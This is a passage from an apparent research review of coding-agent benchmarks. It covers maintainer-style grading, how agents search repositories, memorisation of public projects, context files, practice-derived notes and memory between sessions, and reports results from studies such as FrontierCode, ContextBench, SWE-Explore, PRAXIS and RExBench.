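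Several methods check the criteria:

- Hidden tests check that the change works. If a valid change uses different names or wording from the original, a language model adapts the tests to fit.
- The project's own commands check building, formatting and linting.
- The agent's tests have to fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- Limits on files and lines catch changes that stray beyond the task.
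- A language model reads the change and grades matters such as readability and project conventions against the maintainer's written criteria.

A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is

score = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the change meets it and 0 if not. For example, if the blockers carry 60% of the weight and two matters of style carry 20% each, a change that clears every blocker but only one matter of style scores 80%.

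Lu and colleagues describe a C++ task to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. Users would see the same text, but the maintainer had made this a blocker. If somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, the first line of each of these warnings would go to one place and the rest to another. An experienced C++ programmer could have raised this problem without knowing the project's history, so work that fails a maintainer's standard doesn't always fail for lack of project context.

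On the 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, the best result at the launch. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released the same month, scored 29.3%.

Cognition raised the standard in October with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Compared with version 1.1, the tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers, and the model solutions change 89% more lines on average. Cognition also put more emphasis on what it calls thoroughness, which covers requirements that the prompt doesn't state but an agent should be able to infer from the instructions and existing code. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the agent should fix both.

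Scores fell by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon from 47.5% to 26.3%, so the gap between them grew from seven points on the old version to 19 on the new one. Cognition changed the size of the tasks and the strictness of the grading together, so these figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the unstated requirements.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. A maintainer would merge at least 49.1% of its changes, and probably more, because a change can clear every blocker and still lose points. If the changes that cleared every blocker averaged 80%, the share would be 61%.

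When Anthropic set Fable 5.2 to its highest effort level, which lets the model reason the longest, the average cost reached $44.70 a task, but the model scored lower than it did one level down.

FrontierCode may be stricter than ordinary review. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because auditors had found flaws in the original. METR's maintainers were similarly strict with their own projects' old changes, and METR corrected for this. Lu and colleagues give no score for human contributors, so FrontierCode's results can't be corrected by dividing by a human score. Because the benchmark rates agents on much the same abilities that Cognition sells, an outside check of the grading would be useful.

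These results can't be compared exactly with METR's, but they leave little doubt that agents have become much better at producing work that a maintainer would merge. In 2025, METR's reviewers rejected every change they read, while the best current model clears all of a maintainer's blockers about half the time or more, on tasks chosen to be hard.

The remaining failures probably have different causes from those of 2025. Lu and colleagues include the project's guidelines for tests, linting and style in every prompt, much as an AGENTS.md file would, and Cognition says that version 2.0 largely keeps this method. When an agent breaks one of those guidelines, the cause can't be that it failed to find it. The unstated requirements are a harder test, because the prompt doesn't mention the second copy of the bug or which file to look in.

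## Tests of how agents find their way around a repository

When an agent fixes one copy of a bug and leaves the second, it may never have opened the second file, or it may have read the file and missed the connection. The finished change looks the same either way, so several research groups have scored the search for relevant code separately from the fix. Their tests mainly address one of the five explanations for agents' failures, that agents don't find what people have already written.

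### How a search proceeds

Django, a Python framework for building websites, automatically gives some data fields a method for displaying their values, with a name of the form `get_FOO_display()`. A user reported that this automatic method overwrote one that a programmer had written by hand. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, followed an agent through the issue:

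1. The agent listed the repository's files to see how the project was laid out.
2. It searched one folder, `django/db/models/`, for names that fit the pattern `get_.*_display`, and found matches in two files.
3. It opened the first file around the matching lines and saw that Django adds its own method without checking whether one already exists.
4. It looked briefly at the second file, which contains the code behind the method, and then knew what to change.

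The whole run took 37 actions. On other tasks, an agent also follows imports, the lines where a file names the other files it uses. Each step depends on the last, so a badly chosen keyword can send the agent to the wrong part of the project.

Many agents search with ordinary shell commands such as `grep`, which prints every line that contains a given word. Others use a search tool that returns a list of short passages. According to *RepoNav* (2026), an agent using shell commands has to work out the project's structure from raw output, while a list of passages shows little of how they fit together. Either way, an agent that has reached the right file still has to choose among the functions in it.

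### Recall and precision

Researchers score a search with two fractions:

recall = relevant lines found / all relevant lines

precision = relevant lines found / all lines returned

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from scikit-learn, where a function called `fowlkes_mallows_score` multiplied two integers and the product could be too large for a 32-bit integer. The reference answer contains 26 relevant lines, 21 in the function's file and five in its tests. Codex returned five passages totalling 143 lines, which included 13 of the 26 relevant lines. Its recall was 50% (13/26) and its precision was 9% (13/143).

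Whether precision or recall matters more depends on what happens after the search. *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) distinguishes two setups. In the first, the agent that writes the fix can still open other files, so it loses some time reading irrelevant ones but may still find a file that the search missed. Recall becomes much more important in the second, where the agent sees only what the search returned and can't look for missing files.

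### How much of the relevant code agents find

To measure recall, someone has to decide which code is relevant. For *CONTEXTBENCH*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked experienced developers to do this for 1,136 issues from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The researchers favoured issues that few agents had solved, or whose fixes were large or scattered. For each issue, a developer started from the human fix and marked the functions, classes and data it depended on. GPT-5 then tried to fix the issue using only the marked code. If one of its attempts passed the tests, a second developer removed any marked code that seemed unnecessary. If none did, up to two more developers marked the code afresh. The final selections average about 460 lines in four files.

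Li and colleagues ran four models on 500 of the issues, all with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that relies on shell commands:

| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0% | 66.5% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 75.2% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |
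| Devstral 2 | 66.0% | 69.3% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |

They conclude that models favour recall over precision and so retrieve a lot of irrelevant code. This was true of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they chose lines, but the other two models had higher precision than recall. The models also read code very differently. GPT-5 took about six steps per issue and read 119 lines at a time, while Devstral 2 took 22 steps and read 12 lines at a time.

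SWE-Explore tests agents on 848 issues from 203 projects in ten languages. For each issue, an agent has to return the five passages it considers most relevant, but does not have to fix anything. To build the reference answers, Zhang and colleagues collected at least two runs per issue in which strong models had solved it, and kept the lines that the models had read in every run. A language model proposed further passages that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand.

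Five general-purpose agents, including Claude Code and Codex, all running on GPT-5.4, found 64% to 68% of the reference files but only 14% to 19% of the reference lines. Two standard keyword-ranking methods found 8% and 14% of the files. In the scikit-learn example, one of these methods returned the project's issue template, its contribution guide and two pages of documentation, because words like "overflow" and "RuntimeWarning" are more common there than in the code.

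Much of the low line recall that Zhang and colleagues see as a central bottleneck may come from how they measured it. Their reference answers average 1,578 lines. On a task of that size, an agent that returned five 60-line functions could not score above 19%, even if every line was relevant. In the scikit-learn example, the reference passage runs from line 850 to line 870, but the function ends at line 859. Without the 11 lines after the function, Codex's recall would be 13/15, or 87%.

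With the same scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a line recall of 59% on ContextBench and 12% on SWE-Explore. The two tests differ in their issues, the length of their reference answers, and the limit on what an agent may return, so neither percentage means much on its own.

The research system CoSIL reached a line recall of 79% on SWE-Explore. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the way it follows links between pieces of code. In their worked example, however, CoSIL returned whole files, which raises recall regardless of the search method.

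The results for files are easier to interpret. Agents usually find the right part of the project but miss about a third of the files that successful runs relied on. Even this figure may slightly overstate how much they miss, since an agent can use all five of its passages on one file. In the scikit-learn example, four of Claude Code's five passages came from the same file.

### Whether better search leads to more fixes

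On ContextBench, the two models with the highest line recall also fixed the most issues. A stronger model may be better at both, so Li and colleagues' comparison of five scaffolds, all running GPT-5, is more informative. Mini-SWE-agent had the highest line recall, 61%, and fixed 47% of the issues. OpenHands had a recall of 47% and fixed 49%. The more elaborate scaffolds gained little over Mini-SWE-agent's plain shell commands. Finding more of the marked lines made no visible difference to the number of issues fixed, although gaps of a few points on 500 issues could be due to chance.

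Zhang and colleagues tested the link directly on 150 issues. They gave a fixed repair agent only the passages that a search had returned and hid the rest of the repository:

| Source of the passages | Issues fixed |
|---|---|
| Reference answer | 59.7% |
| CoSIL | 59.3% |
| Codex | 50.3% |
| Claude Code | 48.0% |
| OpenHands | 47.7% |
| OrcaLoca | 45.3% |
| Better of the two keyword methods | 26.0% |
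| Random passages | 4.7% |

Search matters when the repair agent can't search the repository itself. But replacing Codex's passages with the reference answers adds only nine points, and about 40% of the issues remain unfixed. Agents with access to the whole repository had solved all of these issues at least twice. Either the reference answers leave out something useful, or an agent needs to explore the repository while it works.

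Across all the search methods, the share of returned code that was useful correlated with the repair rate at 0.95. Much of that correlation comes from the wide gap between agents and keyword or random search. The relationship is weaker among the agents themselves. OrcaLoca, a system built for locating bugs, found only 13% of the reference files over the full benchmark, compared with 65% for OpenHands, yet their repair rates are almost the same.

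In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the repair agent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the reference passages. On easier issues, the repair rate stayed low up to 50% and jumped between 50% and 75%, possibly because a fix required several pieces of evidence together. Once the agent had at least 75% of the passages, adding irrelevant code did little harm. On harder issues, adding reference passages or irrelevant code made much less difference.

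Agents can also find the right code and then not use it. Li and colleagues had each agent list the code it considered essential before it submitted a fix, then compared the list with what the agent had looked at earlier. Their measure of how much went unused was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. An agent may be influenced by code it doesn't list. Still, a better search tool would not help with passages an agent has already read and dropped.

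Both benchmarks define relevance as what is needed to pass the tests, which leaves out much of what maintainers look for in a finished change. In the scikit-learn example, mini-SWE-agent returned a page of the project's release notes, which the scoring counted as irrelevant, though a contributor might well need it to get the fix merged. Likewise, an agent could get a perfect score on the `copy` bug without opening the page that contains the two-release rule for deprecations.

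### Guessing instead of looking

Agents in SWE-Explore only have to search, whereas in ordinary work an agent first has to decide that there is something to look for. In transcripts from their main study, Kwa and colleagues saw agents guess how an interface worked before reading its manual, and rarely look for information they lacked.

Guessing how to use a well-known tool is often efficient, because the model has in effect read the manual in training. Guessing fails on a tool that exists only inside one company, but a wrong command produces an error message, which prompts the agent to check the manual. The agent usually gets no error when it misjudges what a project's maintainers want, for example by repairing scikit-learn's `copy` setting instead of deprecating it.

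*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) found the same habit outside programming projects. Roig read 900 runs by three open models on small office tasks, such as answering questions from a database. The models sometimes guessed table and column names they could have looked up, and sometimes replaced a missing item with a plausible alternative. All three models are now well behind the best. DeepSeek V3.1, the most reliable of the three, has the same architecture as a lower-scoring predecessor. Roig, who works for the company behind the test, attributes its advantage to further training. If he is right, developers can train models to check before they act, and newer models may do so more often.

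### Larger codebases

Keyword search gets harder as a project grows, because each word turns up in more places. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* gives the example of Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. Kubernetes has 1.4 million lines of Go code in 22,000 files, and an agent that searched it for one component, an allocator, got hundreds of matches in dozens of folders. By comparison, the average repository in SWE-Explore has 759 files and about 180,000 lines, not counting tests.

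Sourcegraph sells a code search tool, and its benchmark, CodeScaleBench, compares agents with and without it. Sourcegraph reports that agents with the tool were faster and cheaper, and got better results on tasks that involved large codebases or several repositories. They also found more of the relevant code, especially on those tasks, as one would expect if size makes navigation harder. But the company has a commercial interest in the result, and the comparison doesn't measure how quickly an agent's success falls as a codebase grows.

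Salesforce, which also sells AI coding tools, varies size more directly in its benchmark LoCoBench-Agent. Salesforce's *Beyond 100K Tokens* describes tasks with 10,000 to one million tokens of material. The benchmark builds on *LoCoBench*, for which Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 codebases from written specifications. These average about 50 files and 15,000 lines each, a twelfth of the average in SWE-Explore. They also have no old bugs, abandoned approaches or former maintainers. Tests on these codebases can measure how much code an agent can handle, but not how it copes with a project whose history it doesn't know.

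### Repositories that models already know

ContextBench and SWE-Explore use public projects, many of them famous. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partial context, the repair agent did worse on easier issues when it had a quarter of the relevant code than when it had none. They suspect that with no code, the model relied on what it had memorized about the project. An agent that has memorized where the code is doesn't have to search for it, so tests on famous projects may overstate how well it would navigate an unfamiliar one.

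In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested the memory of ten models by asking which file needed changing to fix an issue. The models had the issue's text and the project's name, but no access to the repository. On SWE-bench Verified, they named a correct file 60% to 76% of the time, with OpenAI's o3 among the best. On newer issues from the same projects, the range was 50% to 68%. On 245 issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas, no model got above 53%. The pattern remained after the researchers removed issues that mentioned a file path or an import.

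Liang and colleagues infer that the models remember both particular benchmark issues and the layout of the projects they come from. The first inference is open to several objections. Anyone who knows scikit-learn could connect an issue about `TfidfVectorizer` to the library's text-processing code without having seen the fix. Some projects may also have more predictable file names than others. The researchers compared repository sizes and issue lengths for some of their test sets, but not for the seven popular projects.

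They also gave models the code leading up to each change and let them continue it. At least one section matched the human fix exactly in 12% to 32% of tasks, depending on the model. When a fix changes only one line, though, a good programmer might write the same line without having seen it.

Either kind of memory gives an agent a head start that it wouldn't have in a private repository, so the difference between them hardly matters for judging navigation. The size of the head start is more useful to know, and Chen and colleagues measured it by disguising familiar projects. They replaced the names of files, functions and classes with consistent alternatives, reworded the issue, reordered the code and rewrote the passages near the bug so that they looked different but behaved the same. They left the tests and the bug unchanged.

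| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Actions, original | Actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, which may explain its large drop. In the other three models, new names caused most of the drop. On their own they lowered scores by 6 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by two points at most. In the two models whose actions Chen and colleagues categorised, more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the repository. In the disguised version of the Django issue, `django/db/models/fields/` became `storage_engine/object_models/entries/`. The agent could no longer go straight to a familiar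 folder and took 217 actions, but it reached the same fix.

Renaming may also remove information that would help a newcomer. Chen and colleagues turned Django's `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, and "query" is a better clue than "ledger" to code that queries a database. To check whether renaming itself made the tasks harder, they tried it on 110 issues filed after GPT-5.4-mini came out. The model solved 19 with the original names and 19 with the new ones. That is reassuring, but a drop proportional to the earlier one would have meant only four or five fewer solutions, a difference too small for 110 issues to rule out.

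The agents kept between 75% and 92% of their original success rate when the projects were disguised. Memory of famous projects therefore inflates agents' scores on them, but doesn't account for most of their success.

Compared with the maintainers' working times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on stdlib-js and hypothesis than the models did in METR's internal repository. Clearer issues could help explain the difference, as could memory, since both projects are public and the model may have learned their layout in training. Epoch AI likewise warns that results on SWE-bench Verified might not carry over to closed-source code.

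### How far newer models have moved on

Every model in these tests has since been surpassed, and all of the results came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The ten models in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the four in ContextBench date from 2025. SWE-Explore includes models from early 2026, but its results don't show steady progress from older models to newer ones. With mini-SWE-agent as the scaffold, GPT-5.4 found 66% of the reference files and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 54%, but Gemini 3 Pro, also newer than Sonnet 4.5, found only 37%.

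Newer agents seem to search for longer. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, runs a test in which agents answer questions about complex codebases. In July 2026 it raised the limit for newer models, such as Muse Spark and GLM 5.2, from 250 steps to 500 to leave more room for exploration. Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that more exploration helps. DeepSeek-v4-Flash explored far more than GPT-5.4-mini and lost 8% of its successes to the disguise, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 24%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite also explored a lot and still lost 25%, though on tasks chosen because models seemed to remember them.

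The closest evidence for current models comes from FrontierCode 2.0, whose tasks have unstated requirements. But its scores combine searching, judgement and programming, so they can't show how many failures start with the agent not opening a file it needed. Testing a current model with Chen and colleagues' disguise, or running ContextBench's measurements on a private repository, would come closer to an answer.

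## Experiments that give agents the missing project knowledge

Even an agent that searches well can find only the information people have made available to it. In a 2025 comment on METR's study, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie argued that agents lack project context mainly because nobody has given it to them yet. METR's contractors took roughly ten times as long as its maintainers, and he attributed most of that difference to onboarding, since the contractors had to learn a project the maintainers already knew.

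A model reads much faster than a person, so an agent could onboard quickly. But the usual scaffolds leave out much of what a new employee would see, such as chat threads, emails, plans, priorities and records of meetings. Albanie calls this unused material a *context overhang*. Companies keep it in formats meant for people, and giving it to an agent creates security risks, but he expects the economic benefits to overcome both obstacles.

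Agents might then be better prepared than any employee. He imagines one that knows the 100 most relevant public repositories, 1,000 issues, 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads. He says he often sticks with inferior tools because learning new ones takes too long, a delay that would matter much less to an agent. He predicts that time horizons will jump once agents get this material, then rise more smoothly as the most useful sources run out.

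A prediction market on the next doubling of the time horizon resolved to "yes" after METR tested OpenAI's o3 model. That result hardly tests the argument, because METR designed its main tasks to require little project context. METR (2026) still lists this as one of the ways the tasks differ from real work.

Experiments can test one step of the argument, which is that agents given the missing information would gain most of what people gain from onboarding. Naur would have rejected this step because he thought nobody could write down a program's theory. The experiments so far have given agents notes about the code or hints from experts, but not the company emails and chat threads that Albanie had in mind.

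### Testing context files

The simplest way to brief an agent is to give it a context file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested how much this helps on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. Each model attempted every task once with no context file, once with a file it had generated using its tool's recommended settings, and once with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the change passed all the tests.

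| Model | Solved, no file | Solved, model-written file | Solved, developers' file | Cost, no file | Cost, model-written file | Cost, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

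On average, the models solved 59.6% of the tasks with no file, 57.8% with a model-written file and 62.0% with the developers' file. The four-point gap between the two kinds of file is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.038), but neither success rate differed reliably from the rate with no file. Model-written files raised the cost by an average of 23%, and developers' files by about 19%. On 300 SWE-bench tasks, model-written files again made no reliable difference to the success rate and raised the cost by 20%.

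The agents did follow the context files. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which helps explain the higher cost. But they needed about as many steps to reach a relevant file as they did without the context files, even though nearly all of those written by three of the four models contained an overview of the repository. GPT-5.1 mini needed more steps because it searched for the context file and reread it, even though the text was already in its prompt.

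Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with newer models on tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 53% of its runs with no context file and 56% with the developers' file in its prompt. GPT-5.5 solved 59% without the file and 57% with it. Giving the agents a folder of wiki pages they could consult when they chose didn't help either. But the test had only 15 tasks for Claude and 17 for GPT-5.5, and by Khatri's calculation, a test of that size would miss even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time.

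One file, which warned that the repository's full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With the file, Claude ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. That result comes from only five tasks, and GPT-5.5 showed no such saving.

Both studies count a change as successful if it passes the tests. Many of the faults METR's reviewers found were in style and documentation, which context files often cover, so the measured benefit of these files might be larger if maintainers graded the changes.

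### Repeating what the repository shows, or adding to it

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that model-written context files mostly repeated existing documentation. To test this, they generated the files, deleted all other documentation from the repositories and reran three of the four models. The model-written files then improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A summary of the documentation is useful when the original is gone, whereas developers presumably write their context files assuming that an agent can read the rest of the documentation.

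Better task descriptions made a much bigger difference. Issues in small projects are often vague, so the researchers had an agent rewrite each one as a precise description of the problem and the expected behaviour. This agent could see the finished fix but was told not to reveal it. When they rewrote SWE-bench issues the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen3's from 30.3% to 46.9%, with no context file in either case. For new features, the rewritten description had to give the exact wording of any message the program should print, the detail missing from scikit-learn's `copy` task.

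The rewritten issues may have revealed parts of the solution, although the researchers found no such leaks in their own 138 tasks. If the gain is real, information about the specific task helps agents far more than a general guide to the project. The gain also complicates the main result, because all 138 tasks had rewritten descriptions that may already have contained much of what a context file could have added.

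In April 2026, Meta described its work on a less documented codebase, a data-processing system with more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. Meta found that agents working on it often wrote code that compiled but was subtly wrong. Two configuration modes use different field names for the same operation, and mixing them up silently produces wrong output. Dozens of values labelled "deprecated" must never be removed, because compatibility with saved data depends on them. An agent that knows the usual meaning of "deprecated", as in scikit-learn's two-release rule, would be inclined to remove them.

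Meta had more than 50 specialised agents read every file and record how each module works, how people usually change it, what breaks it and what unwritten knowledge they could infer from its comments. They produced 59 context files of 25 to 35 lines, each with common commands, a few key files, non-obvious rules and links to related files. In preliminary tests on six tasks, agents with these files used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens. The company also reports that getting guidance on complex work now takes about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and asking engineers.

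These are a company's results for its own system, and it gives no success rates for finished code with and without the files. Its claim that nobody had written the rules down before also seems inconsistent with the instruction to look for them in code comments. Some of the knowledge was probably already scattered through the code.

Meta answers academic findings against model-written files by noting that models already know projects such as Django from training. That objection applies to the SWE-bench tasks, but much less to the 138 tasks from lesser-known repositories, where model-written files didn't help either. A better explanation, suggested by the experiment without documentation, is that Meta's files recorded rules that no other document explained, while most model-written files in the academic study repeated what agents could already read.

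### Learning a codebase by practising on it

Giving an agent the right code may not be enough for it to solve a task. *PRAXIS* began with KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks in specialised projects. Using the OpenHands scaffold, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of the tasks. Its success rate rose to about 23% when the researchers gave it the source code of everything the correct solution depended on, and to about 24% when they added an agent's summaries of that code. The small gain from the source code alone suggests that search was not the main obstacle.

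One failed task shows what was still missing. The agent had to write a function that set up a system for finding relevant passages in documents and passing them to a language model. The system compares texts by converting them into lists of numbers called embeddings. In this project, another part of the program puts every question into a fixed template before converting it, so stored passages need the same template or the embeddings won't match properly. The agent converted the passages without the template.

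The function also had to register its language model with a shared router, where later stages would look it up. The agent passed the model directly to the search engine and never registered it, so those stages used a default instead. No document mentioned either requirement. The code ran without an error message but failed every test.

Each rule could have been stated in a sentence, so neither is tacit in Polanyi's sense. There was also evidence of both in the code, where one part of the program applied the template and others looked up the router. But nothing in the agent's task connected these pieces.

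*PRAXIS* draws three conclusions about such knowledge. It becomes apparent mainly when someone tries to change the code, it is spread across components that depend on each other, and an agent without it doesn't realise that anything is missing. The researchers built their method around these properties:

1. The system selects functions that contain the project's own rules, that many other functions call, or that call many others. It deletes the code inside each function, and an agent rewrites it from a description. The system then runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent any differences. The agent has up to three rounds to correct its work.
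2. The agent turns the differences into short notes. A note states a rule, when it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the agent still can't match the original function, it sees the original code before writing the notes.
3. The system attaches each note to the function it concerns. It also copies notes to connected functions, up to four steps away, if a language model judges them relevant there.
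4. When an agent later opens, searches for or edits one of these functions, the relevant notes appear automatically, provided that their confidence is at least 0.7.

If several notes express the same rule, the system merges them and calculates a combined confidence:

combined confidence = 1 − (1 − *c₁*)(1 − *c₂*)…

For example, two notes with a confidence of 0.6 are each too weak to appear, but their combined confidence is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. This formula treats them as independent evidence, although the same model wrote both and may have made the same mistake twice.

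The researchers kept the functions used for practice separate from those in the test. The share of KoCo-Bench tasks solved was:

| Scaffold and model | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.8% |

The strongest competing system, OpenCollab, solved 27.5% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The percentages imply a benchmark of 131 tasks, so the system with the notes solved 42 tasks and OpenCollab solved 36. GPT-5.5 gained the most from the notes, but without them it solved fewer tasks than DeepSeek-V3.2 in the same scaffold, which is surprising for a newer and generally stronger model. Something in the setup may have held GPT-5.5 back, and the notes may have helped it work around that problem as well as supplying project knowledge.

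Other versions of the method help show where the improvement came from. When the agent took notes by reading the code instead of practising, success fell from 32.1% to 27.5%. When the agent had notes from practice but got them through a search for similar wording, success fell to 28.2%. Each drop amounted to only five or six tasks, but both results fit the idea that agents fail to look for knowledge they don't know they lack. On a separate benchmark of bug fixes in scientific software, the full method raised success from 27.2% to 31.2%.

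Two engineers examined 75 of the notes. About 35% concerned the project's own rules, 24% how to use its interfaces, 23% unstated agreements between components and 15% error handling. Practice can reveal such rules because the existing code already follows them, but it can't reveal plans or reasons that left no trace in the program's behaviour.

### Memory between sessions

Agents can keep notes in context files, dedicated folders or separate databases to carry what they learn from one session to the next. In October 2025, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* counted about 23,000 GitHub matches for one such folder name, `memory-bank`.

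*Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) looked at how often agents relearn the same facts about a repository. Dosu, a company that sells shared memory for agents, had Claude Code and Codex work on past pull requests from the Vercel AI SDK, a public software project. No session had access to another's findings. The company extracted 242 facts about the repository from 107 sessions. Of these, 100 appeared in only one session, 74 recurred across sessions on the same task, and 68 recurred across different tasks.

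The fact agents learned most often, in 59 sessions, was that a package's dependencies must be built before its tests will run. The project's AGENTS.md already listed the build step, and Codex had loaded that file in every run. In one session, Codex's tests failed because they couldn't import a package that was installed but had no compiled output. Codex had to work out that the build step would fix the problem, much like Ryle's chess pupil, who knew the maxims but not when to apply them.

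The counts cover facts that Dosu extracted from the sessions, not 59 identical failures, so in some sessions the agents may have lost little or no time on the build step. Dolezal also doesn't show that shared memory would have improved the agents' work. When Dosu checked pages it had saved from earlier sessions, it found wrong file paths and a claim that the cited source didn't support.

An agent with bad memories can perform worse than one with none. *PRAXIS* reports that SWE-Exp, which stores lessons from earlier work, solved only 7.8% of the KoCo-Bench tasks, while the same model and scaffold solved 19.1% without stored lessons. *PRAXIS* attributes the lower score to lessons that were too general and were not checked for quality.

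Their own system can keep learning during real tasks and adjusts its confidence in a note after each use. If the task succeeds and the note contributed, confidence *c* becomes 1 − 0.8(1 − *c*). If the task fails, it becomes 0.8*c*. A note at 0.8 rises to 0.84 or falls to 0.64, where agents no longer see it. This removes bad advice quickly, but one failure with an unrelated cause can also remove a correct note.

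Correct notes become wrong when the code changes. Gholinejad found that many locations named in context files no longer existed. Outdated rules are harder to detect than missing files. *Executable Code Knowledge* proposes attaching each rule to the function that implements it. In one example, a function returns a discount rate of 0.9. The attached note explains that VIP customers get 10% off orders above 100 and names a test that checks the discount.

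The system saves fingerprints of the function, the note, the function's stated requirements and the supporting tests. A fingerprint is a short code that changes whenever the text it represents changes. The note counts as valid only if all the fingerprints match those from the last check and its tests still pass. In an experiment with three Python projects, the system detected all 50 changes that should have made notes stale and ignored 17 unrelated edits in the same files. An ordinary file of rules, which is plain text with no checking mechanism, detected none of the 50.

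Plain text still delivered the information well. Rules generated from up-to-date notes led models to the exact test in all 11 relevant cases, compared with nine when the models got the notes in their original form. Fingerprints are useful for maintenance, though they have limits there too. They trigger a warning when a function is harmlessly rewritten but may miss a policy change elsewhere. For example, scikit-learn's switch to `FutureWarning` affected how contributors should deprecate any feature, not only code that already had a note.

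*Executable Code Knowledge* didn't test whether fresher notes led agents to write better code, but it cites another benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, in which guidance for the wrong version of a program sometimes made agents perform worse. Meta's automated jobs check and repair its context files every few weeks, though a rule can go out of date between checks.

### Failures that remain

An agent can have all the information it needs and still fail. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 AI research projects. In each task, an agent had to extend an existing paper's code to run a new experiment. In one task, the original paper had tested whether language models could learn invented words from a definition. The agent had to rerun the test with real English words, chosen by how common they were and given the correct grammatical endings.

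Experts wrote the instructions and made sure the paper, code and instructions contained everything needed for a solution. They then added two levels of hints. The first pointed to relevant files or gave details that were hard to find, and the second added step-by-step guidance. An agent succeeded if its code produced the same results as an expert's, or results within a narrow range when chance played a part. The table shows success rates over five runs per task with OpenHands. It includes Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers tested later.

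| Model | No hints | Hints on where to look | Step-by-step hints as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 62% | 50% |

Hints on where to look helped every model, so finding information was part of the problem even though none was missing. More detailed hints had mixed effects. On one task, Opus 4.5 failed all five runs without hints, succeeded in all five when told where to look, and failed all five with the detailed hints. On another, its successes rose from one to two to five across the same three conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved one task every time until the detailed hints told it to use an existing helper function, which it used incorrectly. A different model followed the same hint successfully, so the hint wasn't wrong.

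On two of the 12 tasks, no model succeeded at any hint level. On one of them, Opus 4.5's code ran every time with either level of hints but always gave the wrong result. Edwards and colleagues analysed 24 errors from across the benchmark in code that ran but gave wrong results, and judged 16 of them easy to fix. In one run, GPT-5 misused a library for measuring code complexity, and its program substituted zero when the measurement failed. The experiment finished but only reproduced the original paper's results.

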